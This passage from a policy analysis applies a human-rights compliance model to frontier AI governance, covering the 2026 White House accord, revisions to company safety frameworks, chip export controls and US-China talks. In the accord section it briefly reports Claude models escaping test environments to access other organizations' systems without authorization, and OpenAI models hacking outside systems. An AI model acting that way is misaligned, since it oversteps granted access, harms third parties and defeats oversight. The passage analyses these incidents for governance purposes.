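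The restrictions were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model once the department had it. The department could therefore have broken the terms without Anthropic's knowledge, but it failed to obtain the company's consent. It also remained dependent on outside expertise. Trump allowed agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase out Claude, and the court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos by April.

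Risse and Börzel treat the rule of law as a question of how well a state governs, separate from its ability to enforce decisions, so Judge Lin's ruling is not evidence of limited statehood. The department's power also does not amount to progress on AI safety. The department was pressing a developer to remove safeguards, and a government strong enough to enforce a safety norm is also strong enough to do that. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) concludes that companies need agreed international red lines to support them when they refuse an unsafe use.

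### States with no frontier developer

Most governments that sign declarations on frontier AI have no frontier developer based in their country. Chile, for example, signed the Bletchley Declaration and can enforce its laws on companies in Chile, but the frontier developers the declaration concerns are based elsewhere. This differs from limited statehood as Risse and Börzel define it, which concerns places and people inside a state's own borders. The result is similar, though, because the government makes a commitment it cannot enforce on the rule targets, the companies that would have to comply.

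Even the European Union needed American consent when it sought access to Mythos. PPC Land, citing CNBC's sources, reports that Anthropic told the European Commission it could not share the model without permission from the US government, which generally opposed giving it to other governments. The Commission confirmed an agreement on 1 June. Eleven days later, the Commerce Department's order cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for users in every country.

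A large market gives a government some power over foreign companies. The EU uses this power in its AI Act, which sets conditions for models sold in Europe. A small country that did the same might lose access to the product. Global Partners Digital suggests that middle powers work together on a short agenda of red lines, transparency guidelines and incident reporting. They could then pool their testers and customers, but they still could not inspect a model being trained in California unless the developer or the US government allowed it.

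The United States has the same problem with Chinese developers, which will not submit their models to an American review. Britain is a mixed case. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American, as are the other leading developers that the British institute tests.

### How each kind of state rates

The table has separate ratings for a government's ability to stop a release and its ability to judge whether a model is dangerous, because the American cases show that a government can be good at one and poor at the other. The last column gives the main reason for weak control.

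| Kind of state | Ability to stop a release | Ability to judge a model | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High for closed models | Mid-level | Will, with a real shortage of testers |
| China | High for public services | Unclear from public evidence | Unclear |
| Britain | Low for models built abroad | Mid-level, while companies cooperate | Both: no power to demand models, and most developers abroad |
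| Large market without a leading developer, such as the EU | Mid-level, within its own market | Dependent on access | Capacity to reach developers |
| Smaller state without a developer | Low | Low | Capacity |

The United States therefore does not have limited statehood in the frontier AI sector in the way that Italy has it in the south. American officials can find the companies, and the companies obey, but the officials' knowledge is limited. How much this matters depends on the norm. A rule that developers must hand over each new model 30 days before release would be easy to enforce, because a missed deadline is obvious. To enforce the Seoul promise to halt a model whose risks are intolerable, officials would have to measure those risks themselves or take the developer's word for them.

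More pressure on the US government could produce a reporting law, but the government would still need hiring and research to have enough people to read the reports. These measures would not be enough for open models. Once people have downloaded the weights, no government can recover every copy, so its only chance to act is before the developer publishes them.

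## How centralized is compliance when private companies build the systems?

A government that promises safe AI depends on companies to keep that promise. In the revised spiral model, this is a problem of centralization. Risse and Börzel expect compliance to be harder when several independent actors have to negotiate before anything changes.

### From executions to family customs

The human rights cases can be roughly ordered by how centralized compliance is. The death penalty, which the state carries out itself, is the most centralized, followed by torture by soldiers and then torture by local police. Female genital cutting, which families decide on, is the least centralized.

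Compliance is less centralized when more people have to comply and when the government has less power to give them orders. In the human rights cases, these two conditions mostly change together, so it rarely matters which one makes compliance harder. They don't in frontier AI, where few companies train the most capable models but no president or minister commands any of them.

Leaders can also use a chain of command to order people to break a norm. Risse and Börzel point out that the efforts to weaken the ban on torture after 2001 came from the top of the American government, not from the military. Centralization makes it easier for leaders to carry out their decisions, so it helps compliance only while they want to comply.

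### Few companies but no chain of command

The small number of companies makes them easier to monitor. By December 2025 twelve developers had published safety frameworks, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Nobody could draw up a comparable list of the families that practise genital cutting. If a developer misses a public deadline, journalists and regulators know which company to question.

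Governments have less direct control over AI developers than over their armies. A general who ignores an order can lose his command the same day. A developer's chief executive answers to a board and investors, so a government that wants something from the company has to pass a law, offer a contract or make a threat. In 2026 the US government got Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours, but it could not get the company to accept the Defense Department's terms. Armies also report routinely to their governments, whereas officials rely on developers for much of what they know about them.

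The small number of companies therefore helps most with promises that outsiders can check, and much less with a promise to halt a dangerous model.

Between a government's promise and the behaviour of a model in use there are three links:

- **State to developer.** This resembles the relation between a national government and local police. The state has laws and money to press with, but it did not appoint the people in charge.
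- **Leadership to teams.** Inside a developer, managers can instruct and dismiss staff, much as in an army.
- **Developer to those who deploy or modify the model.** This can be fairly tight when the developer runs the model on its own servers. When anyone can download the model, it is about as loose as the link between a government and families.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. By December the White House was listing Musk's company as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft,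 which have both published safety frameworks, were not among the six, and neither was any Chinese developer.

Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond a test environment. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet during an evaluation and got into other organizations' systems without authorization.

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure the models do not hack into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working. An independent committee of the board receives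 reports from the company's teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with their findings.

None of this is a legal requirement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations but promises none.

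Like the Seoul promises, the accord counts as commitment even though it is voluntary. Compliance is also more centralized than under a treaty that a government signs on its companies' behalf, because the companies that made the promise must keep it themselves. The weakness is that no higher authority has agreed to enforce it.

The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,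 chairs the task force. One of his vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the memorandum that justified designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, so at least one signatory, Anthropic, has reason to take the task force's requests seriously.

### From the president to a release decision

Suppose one of the six companies plans to release a new model in February 2027. The promise of an outside audit has to pass from the president to the company, then to an auditor, then to the board, and finally to whoever decides on the release.

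The company will probably hire an auditor on time, because hiring one costs little compared with training a frontier model and missing the deadline would be embarrassing. The accord has no penalty for missing the deadline. The administration could use its other powers to threaten the company, but Trump has said he wants the industry to regulate itself.

The promise is more likely to fail once the company has to decide what the auditor may see. The published terms don't prevent the company from choosing the auditor, paying for the work and defining its scope. The schedule makes this worse because the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so an audit could begin before there is anything to audit against. Those standards will also be the company's own. The auditor's task has become less clear too. In September it was to assess whether the company's controls were working. The White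 House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the internal team and the external auditor are to "monitor model safety", which could mean a larger job or be a loose summary.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies' control over their own evaluations with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers when they raised concerns. Outside auditors should be more independent than Boeing employees, but they may still depend on the company to explain what they are looking at, because the expertise needed to evaluate frontier models comes largely from building them.

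If the auditors find a serious problem, they report it to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the finding or send it to the government. Stelling and colleagues searched the twelve safety frameworks for a promise to let outside evaluators report without interference and found none. The auditors also have no deadline, as Stan notes, so the February release could come before their report.

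Even if a report is prompt and critical, the accord does not require the company to delay the model's release. The committee has to make sure that the company fixes the problem, but the company could release the model in February, fix the problem in April and still say that it had kept its word.

Barkett and colleagues argue that an organization can complete every safety procedure and still have a disaster. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, NASA held a meeting at which a contractor's engineers argued against launching in freezing weather, but NASA launched anyway.

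### Orders and warnings inside a developer

A developer's leaders can tell their teams what to do, and most safety frameworks are fairly clear about how those leaders will decide. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to proceed with a model. Stelling and colleagues found these procedures to be the strongest part of company decision-making.

Companies have much weaker arrangements for getting warnings to senior leaders or making those leaders act on them. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group.

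Barkett and colleagues call the loss of safety information between departments "structural secrecy". Staff divide up the work and report through managers, so what a safety team knows may never reach the people who approve a release, even if nobody hides it. Their evidence about AI companies is mostly analogy and the public departures of safety researchers who said that products had taken priority. They chose three thoroughly investigated disasters and acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often the same habits end in failure.

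According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the White House signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the warnings reached the company's leaders, so more centralization would not have helped. The case is closer to the Bush administration's conduct on torture than to a government that cannot control its local police.

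### What happened to earlier promises

Fifteen companies in 2023, and Apple a year later, made eight voluntary commitments to Joe Biden's White House on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

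The companies met 53.3% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they already had a commercial reason to do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The 22.9% figure cannot be right, because with eleven zeros and no full marks the average could not exceed about 21%.

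A company scored zero when the researchers found too little public evidence that it had kept its promise, so a zero does not show that it broke the promise. The companies had not promised to publish such evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and some had good reason to say little about security. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of the 16 made no models of that kind and so met the commitment without doing anything. The scores do not distinguish companies that changed their behaviour because of the promise from those that would have acted the same way without it.

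The White House created no way to monitor the 2023 commitments. The 2026 accord is better in this respect, since it at least provides for someone outside the company to check compliance.

Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments made at Seoul. Stelling and colleagues found twelve published frameworks, which they scored against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practice from every company would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not simply due to unachievable criteria.

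These scores measure how much the companies promised, not how well they kept their promises. Still, a vague promise makes a breach hard to show. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. Neither study can establish whether a company kept the Seoul promise to halt a model whose risks were intolerable.

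### How companies rewrote their frameworks

Companies also change what they have promised. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) followed 710 separate commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. About three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments. If all of these count as improvements, that share falls to just under half.

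The table gives the largest revision that Zhu traced for each of five accord signatories. The sixth signatory, Nvidia, is not among the seven developers. The last column gives the share of changes whose substance and direction a reader could not learn from the company's account of the revision.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
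| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerned AI that speeds up research. The old version referred to a substantial acceleration over the rates of 2020 to 2024 and gave a doubling as an example. The new version replaces those dates with "historical rates" and drops the example, yet the company announced that it had sharpened its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling access for outside researchers and governments. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes did not mention the difference.

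Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit to its framework, but it did not do so for the largest revision. It explained at length why it had loosened unilateral promises, but did not mention dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

Zhu's counts need some caution. They give minor and major commitments equal weight, and weakening a rule may be a sensible correction. Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. They agreed much better on whether the change had weakened a commitment, so that finding is more reliable than the one about announcements.

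The revisions matter more now that the law refers to these documents. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives the state some of the authority over companies that the accord lacks. But a developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days.

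### Models that anyone can download

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can monitor requests and close a customer's account. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither for copies that others run elsewhere. Everyone who downloads the model can modify it or remove its safeguards, and so becomes another rule target.

Many of these new targets are ordinary American businesses. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) covers a report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees. The chairs found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. They consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar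 the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

If an American company such as Airbnb customizes a Chinese model, the US government can regulate the company but cannot make the model's developer test the model before publishing it. The developer answers to the Chinese government. The accord does not cover the developer, and it covers the company only if the company is one of the six signatories. Promoting American open models would bring the developer under American law but would not give it more control over the people who download its models.

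Long supply chains cause a similar problem for labour standards, but a clothing brand can stop buying from a factory that breaks its rules, whereas the developer of an open model has no comparable leverage over its users.

The comparison with genital cutting is too pessimistic about users' intentions, because most businesses that download a model have no wish to misuse it. But it is too optimistic about partial compliance. If half the families in a country give up cutting, half the girls are safer. For harms such as biological weapons, even a very high rate of compliance among users may not be enough, because one person who builds a weapon with a downloaded model can cause a catastrophe.

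### Rivals that may not be free to agree

Anthropic loosened promises it had made alone. A joint promise would be easier to keep, because no company would have to fall behind a rival. But competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law.

On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The claim looks weak if public statements are the only evidence, since executives can favour the same policy without agreeing to act on it. But the suit could still discourage them from holding the private talks they would need to agree on a workable commitment.

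Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies discuss. It is much safer for rivals to agree on a method for auditing models than to agree to delay a model, since a delay directly limits what customers can buy. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which should be the safer kind of cooperation. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

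A law requiring every developer to halt above a certain level of risk would avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of bargaining with one another. It would also make implementation more centralized, at least within one country. A voluntary accord does neither, even if the president signs it.

### How each link rates

The ratings below are for American developers. In China the link from state to developer is tighter for public chatbots, which need official clearance.

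Some promises depend on only some of the links. A company can complete a promised audit before anyone outside uses the model, so customers cannot undermine that promise. But a promise that a model will never help anyone build a weapon depends on every link. If each of three links held 80% of the time, and they failed independently, such a promise would hold only about half the time.

| Link | Centralization | Where a promise is most likely to fail |
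|---|---|---|
| State to developer | Mid-level | The state can intervene in an emergency but has no routine command, and the accord has no penalty |
| Leadership to teams | High for orders, mid-level for warnings | Safety concerns do not reach the people who approve a release, or do not bind them |
| Developer to users of a closed model | Mid-level | The developer can cut off a customer, but has to notice the misuse first |
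| Developer to users of an open model | Low | The developer has no control after the download |

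## How exposed are the United States and China to material pressure?

No higher authority can correct the US or Chinese government if it lets its developers break their safety promises, but other countries can threaten its trade or supplies. The revised spiral model predicts that such threats work less well on powerful states, which can absorb more losses. Powerful states can also retaliate, so a sanction may hurt the countries that impose it more than it hurts the target.

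The 2013 book qualifies this by noting that power is relational. How badly one country can hurt another depends on what the first supplies and whether the second can get it elsewhere, so even a great power can be exposed to one partner. Weak states also do not always give in, and the book cites North Korea and Zimbabwe as poor states that resisted. North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons under United Nations sanctions that began in 2006. Robert Mugabe ruled Zimbabwe for about fifteen years after the European Union first imposed sanctions, until his army removed him. Both governments could leave the population to bear much of the hardship.

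### What China needs from abroad

Chinese developers need advanced chips to train their models. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best ones, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. The US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022 and has changed the limit several times. In November 2026 the best chip that China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind. He was defending American policy, so his estimate of the gap warrants some caution. But if Chinese buyers are holding back because China is trying to build its own chips, they are accepting worse hardware now to be less exposed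 later.

Chinese AI companies could also get around the controls by renting computing power in other countries. The US Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would replace a Biden-era rule on global chip sales, but did not do so until 16 November 2026. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies in the meantime. The new rule requires export licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil.

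China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the US persisted with its rule restricting remote access to advanced semiconductors (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Xi Jinping's meeting with Donald Trump in Shenzhen still went ahead three days after the rule came out. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

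China has retaliated more forcefully in the past. To make its own advanced chips, it needs machines that print extremely small circuits, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the best ones. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019. In 2023 it also restricted some older models, and within days China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The US tightened its own controls in December 2024, and the next day China banned exports of both metals to the US. China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

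### What the United States needs from abroad

China's strongest means of pressure on the US is its control of rare earths, metals used in magnets for car motors, missiles and other products. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for several rare earths, and some car factories soon ran short of them.

In July, the US government lifted the restrictions it had placed on sales of chip-design software to China that spring, as a concession in a deal to restore rare earth shipments. In the autumn it extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of companies already on it, and China responded with much broader rare earth controls. Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100%, but within three weeks both governments agreed to suspend their measures for a year. Shipments were still a problem in September 2026, when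 the White House said it was working with China to return them to "appropriate levels" (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

These episodes are evidence that material pressure can move a great power. But the US gave up only two recent export controls, which an official could cancel with a signature. Risse and Börzel were writing about the harder task of getting a government to keep a commitment that it finds burdensome year after year.

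In principle, Taiwan could damage American AI even more than China could. At the start of the decade, Taiwan made about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips. TSMC now also makes some in Arizona, but American developers could not quickly replace the rest. However, Taiwan relies on American weapons and protection against China, so it would risk far more than the US by withholding chips. The realistic danger is a Chinese blockade or invasion, which would interrupt the supply for reasons unrelated to AI safety and would also hurt Chinese industry.

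The Netherlands is in a similar position. Chipmakers in the US, Taiwan and South Korea depend on ASML's machines, but ASML depends on American components and the Dutch depend on NATO.

Foreign markets are a weaker source of pressure on the US government, partly because penalties such as European fines fall on companies. China has used its market against American chipmakers, for example by barring operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the memory chip maker Micron in 2023. The US similarly ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI companies' products in October 2026. China's Commerce Ministry objected that China keeps AI "safe, controllable, and reliable" (China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

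| Dependency | Who can exploit it | Use so far | Purpose | Target's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: advanced chips | United States | Since 2022 | Limit China's military and technological progress | Foreign data centres, domestic chips, controls on metals |
| China: chipmaking machines | Netherlands, under US pressure | Since 2019 | The same | Domestic development, controls on metals |
| United States: rare earths | China | Since 2025 | Answer tariffs and export controls | Tariff threats, then withdrawal of some export controls |
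| United States: Taiwanese chips | Taiwan, or China by force | None | None | Subsidies for domestic factories, as a precaution |
| United States: Dutch machines | Netherlands | None | None | None needed |
| United States: foreign markets | China, European Union | Chinese ban on Micron in infrastructure, 2023 | Officially cybersecurity, probably retaliation | Protest |

### Pressure for what?

A sanction can enforce a norm only if the target can end it by complying. US limits on chip exports and Chinese limits on rare earth exports do not work this way, because each government is trying to weaken a rival or win a trade dispute. China could test every model for biological risks before release and still not qualify for better chips, and the US would not receive more rare earths for halting a dangerous model.

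The chip controls limit what Chinese developers can build, but they give the Chinese government no reason to regulate those developers more strictly. A supporter could reply that the controls are still a safety measure, because slowing one group of frontier developers gives the others time to be careful. Bessent made a version of this argument in November, when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. He may be right about the attacks, but nothing obliges American companies to use their lead to be careful.

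There are a few exceptions. In October 2019, for example, the US put SenseTime, Megvii and several other Chinese AI companies on its trade blacklist for their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. This was material pressure in support of a human rights norm, applied to a use of AI. The Chinese government denied the abuses and told the US to stay out of its internal affairs. SenseTime raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange in 2021. The model would predict this outcome for a powerful state, but the case is not a severe test because the sanctions were fairly narrow and fell on companies.

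The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 is the closest anyone has come to exchanging chips for safety. It offered advanced chips and models to buyers willing to accept what *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* calls "certain safety and security mitigations". Buyers therefore had an incentive to adopt these measures. But the conditions were mostly meant to stop theft and diversion, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* justified the rule on grounds of national security and foreign policy. China could not qualify on any terms. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

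The US also used export controls in June 2026 to obtain security commitments from Anthropic, but in that case it was pressuring one of its own companies.

### What the two governments have agreed

Each country is the other's main source of material pressure, so a deal between them is the most likely route to mutual restraint. Their officials first met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

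The talks resumed under Trump. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, and Bessent announced that they would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). In September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits in November.

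Much of this was still unsettled two months later. On 11 November Bessent still hoped the two countries would build a notification channel and wanted them to compare their standards for testing models, the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix TV (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

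In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). They did agree on a principle for military AI, which Bessent described in two ways the next day. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that selects its own target would fall under the first, broader version but might not fall under the second.

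The difference matters in the US, where the Defense Department threatened Anthropic in February for refusing to drop its restriction on lethal autonomous warfare. If the principle covers such weapons, the administration has accepted a real limit. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

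### Bargaining or socialization?

In a bargain, each side restrains itself because of what it gets in return and has little reason to continue once the other side stops providing it. Socialization would change what a government regards as normal or acceptable, so its restraint could survive the end of the deal.

The talks of 2026 look mostly like bargaining. The September discussions of AI took place during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent handles tariffs as well as AI, and the same series of summits produced a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027 and plans to cut tariffs on US$30 billion of goods. Some former American officials defend the talks as a source of insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*,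 2026). That is a sensible reason to attend, but it is unrelated to accepting a norm.

There is no sign that either government made a trade concession to secure the military principle, and Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect it. The principle may suit both governments, since neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake. A channel for incidents is useful to both for the same reason, although each will be tempted to keep quiet about an accident that reveals a weakness.

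This makes it hard to tell from the outside whether socialization has begun. If the truce lapses in January, the US stops selling the H200, and China then abandons the incident channel, the channel was probably part of the bargain. If both governments keep using it, they may have formed a habit, or they may just find it convenient. Better evidence of socialization would be a government giving something up for nothing in return, such as cancelling a weapon that no human could properly supervise while its rival kept building one.

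Socialization can still start with a bargain, because campaigners can use even a selfish tactical concession, as they did in Chile. But they can do much less with an agreement whose terms only a few officials know.

### How vulnerable each country is

China is moderately vulnerable to material pressure from the US and the allies that supply its chips and chipmaking machines, and has low vulnerability to pressure from everyone else. American export controls have hurt Chinese developers, but China has found ways around some of them and can retaliate against the rest. It should become less vulnerable as its own chips improve.

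The US also has a mid-level exposure to material pressure from China, because of rare earths. Its exposure to all other countries is low, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, which could hurt it badly but depend on it for their defence.

The United States and China both have low exposure to material pressure over a safety norm. Each is the other's main rival and the only government strong enough to apply that pressure to it, but both have so far used their strength for other goals.

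## Does democracy make the United States easier to persuade or shame?

Foreign threats have little influence over US government decisions on AI safety, which leaves persuasion and shaming. Risse and Börzel expect both to work well in a stable democracy, but the concluding chapter of the 2013 book warns that stable democracies may feel immune to criticism from abroad. That is plausible, because their governments are used to judging other countries' records and their citizens may not like a UN committee judging their own country's.

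The warning suggests that regime type and vulnerability, which the willingness grid treats as separate axes, may not be independent. If a long democratic history makes a government less sensitive to criticism, the United States could score badly on vulnerability for the same reason that it scores well on regime type.

The answer may depend on whether the critics are foreign or domestic. An American president can ignore a foreign parliament, but has to obey the Supreme Court and can lose control of Congress. If so, foreign critics matter mainly when they help people inside the country who have some power over the government. American torture after 2001 is a good test, because both foreign and domestic critics tried to stop it.

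### Torture after 2001

In *The United States and Torture*, Sikkink (2013) asks whether the spiral model works for a country that had apparently already completed it. In 1994, the US ratified the UN convention against torture, which allows no exceptions, even in wartime, and Congress made torture committed abroad a federal crime. In the model's terms, the norm against torture had prescriptive status.

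After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration reinterpreted its obligations. In February 2002, George W. Bush decided that the Geneva Conventions did not protect al-Qaeda prisoners. That August, Justice Department lawyers wrote that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure. The CIA waterboarded three prisoners, one of them 183 times. Officials said their methods were legal and never claimed a right to torture. They also said the methods had prevented attacks, so anyone who objected seemed to be risking American lives.

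Foreign criticism had little effect. In May 2006 the UN Committee against Torture told the US to close its secret prisons and the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay. Bush admitted in September that the secret prisons existed but defended them, and Guantánamo stayed open. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence of kidnapping a Muslim cleric in Milan, and the US extradited none of them. Some European governments were in a poor position to complain, since they had hosted the prisons or helped with the rendition flights.

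Pressure inside the US did more. In April 2004 CBS broadcast photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The Justice Department's memo leaked within weeks, and the department withdrew it. In 2005 Senator John McCain, who had been tortured in Vietnam, got Congress to ban cruel treatment of detainees, and the Senate voted 90 to 9 for the ban. The Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the Geneva Conventions' minimum standards did protect al-Qaeda prisoners. Two days after he took office in January 2009, Barack Obama restricted the CIA to the methods in the Army's interrogation manual, and Congress made that restriction law in 2015.

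But the domestic institutions were slow. The CIA last waterboarded someone in 2003, before the photographs came out, and it kept using other harsh methods until 2007, after the Supreme Court's ruling. Congress gave interrogators legal protection in 2006, Bush vetoed a stricter ban in 2008, and no senior official stood trial.

Public opinion doesn't explain the change either. In Pew's polls from those years, nearly half of Americans said torturing suspected terrorists was often or sometimes justified. McCain and the judges won without a clear public majority behind them, partly because they could point to rules the US had already accepted.

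The damage abroad was limited. *Breaking the Ban?*, a later study by Sikkink and Schmidt, found that American policy did not affect global human rights trends, but did affect the states that helped with the torture, especially those with weak legal protections at home. However, the ban on torture was an old and widely ratified norm, and a powerful government could probably weaken AI safety norms more easily.

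### How the US government answers foreign critics

The US has accepted much less on AI. It joined the Bletchley Declaration under Joe Biden, but Donald Trump's administration has mostly opposed international talk of safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 (CyberScoop, 2025). He also dismissed concern about safety as hand-wringing, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. More than 60 nations signed the summit's joint statement, but the US did not (Associated Press, 2025). Signing would have required little of the US, since the text was mostly about goals such as wider access to AI.

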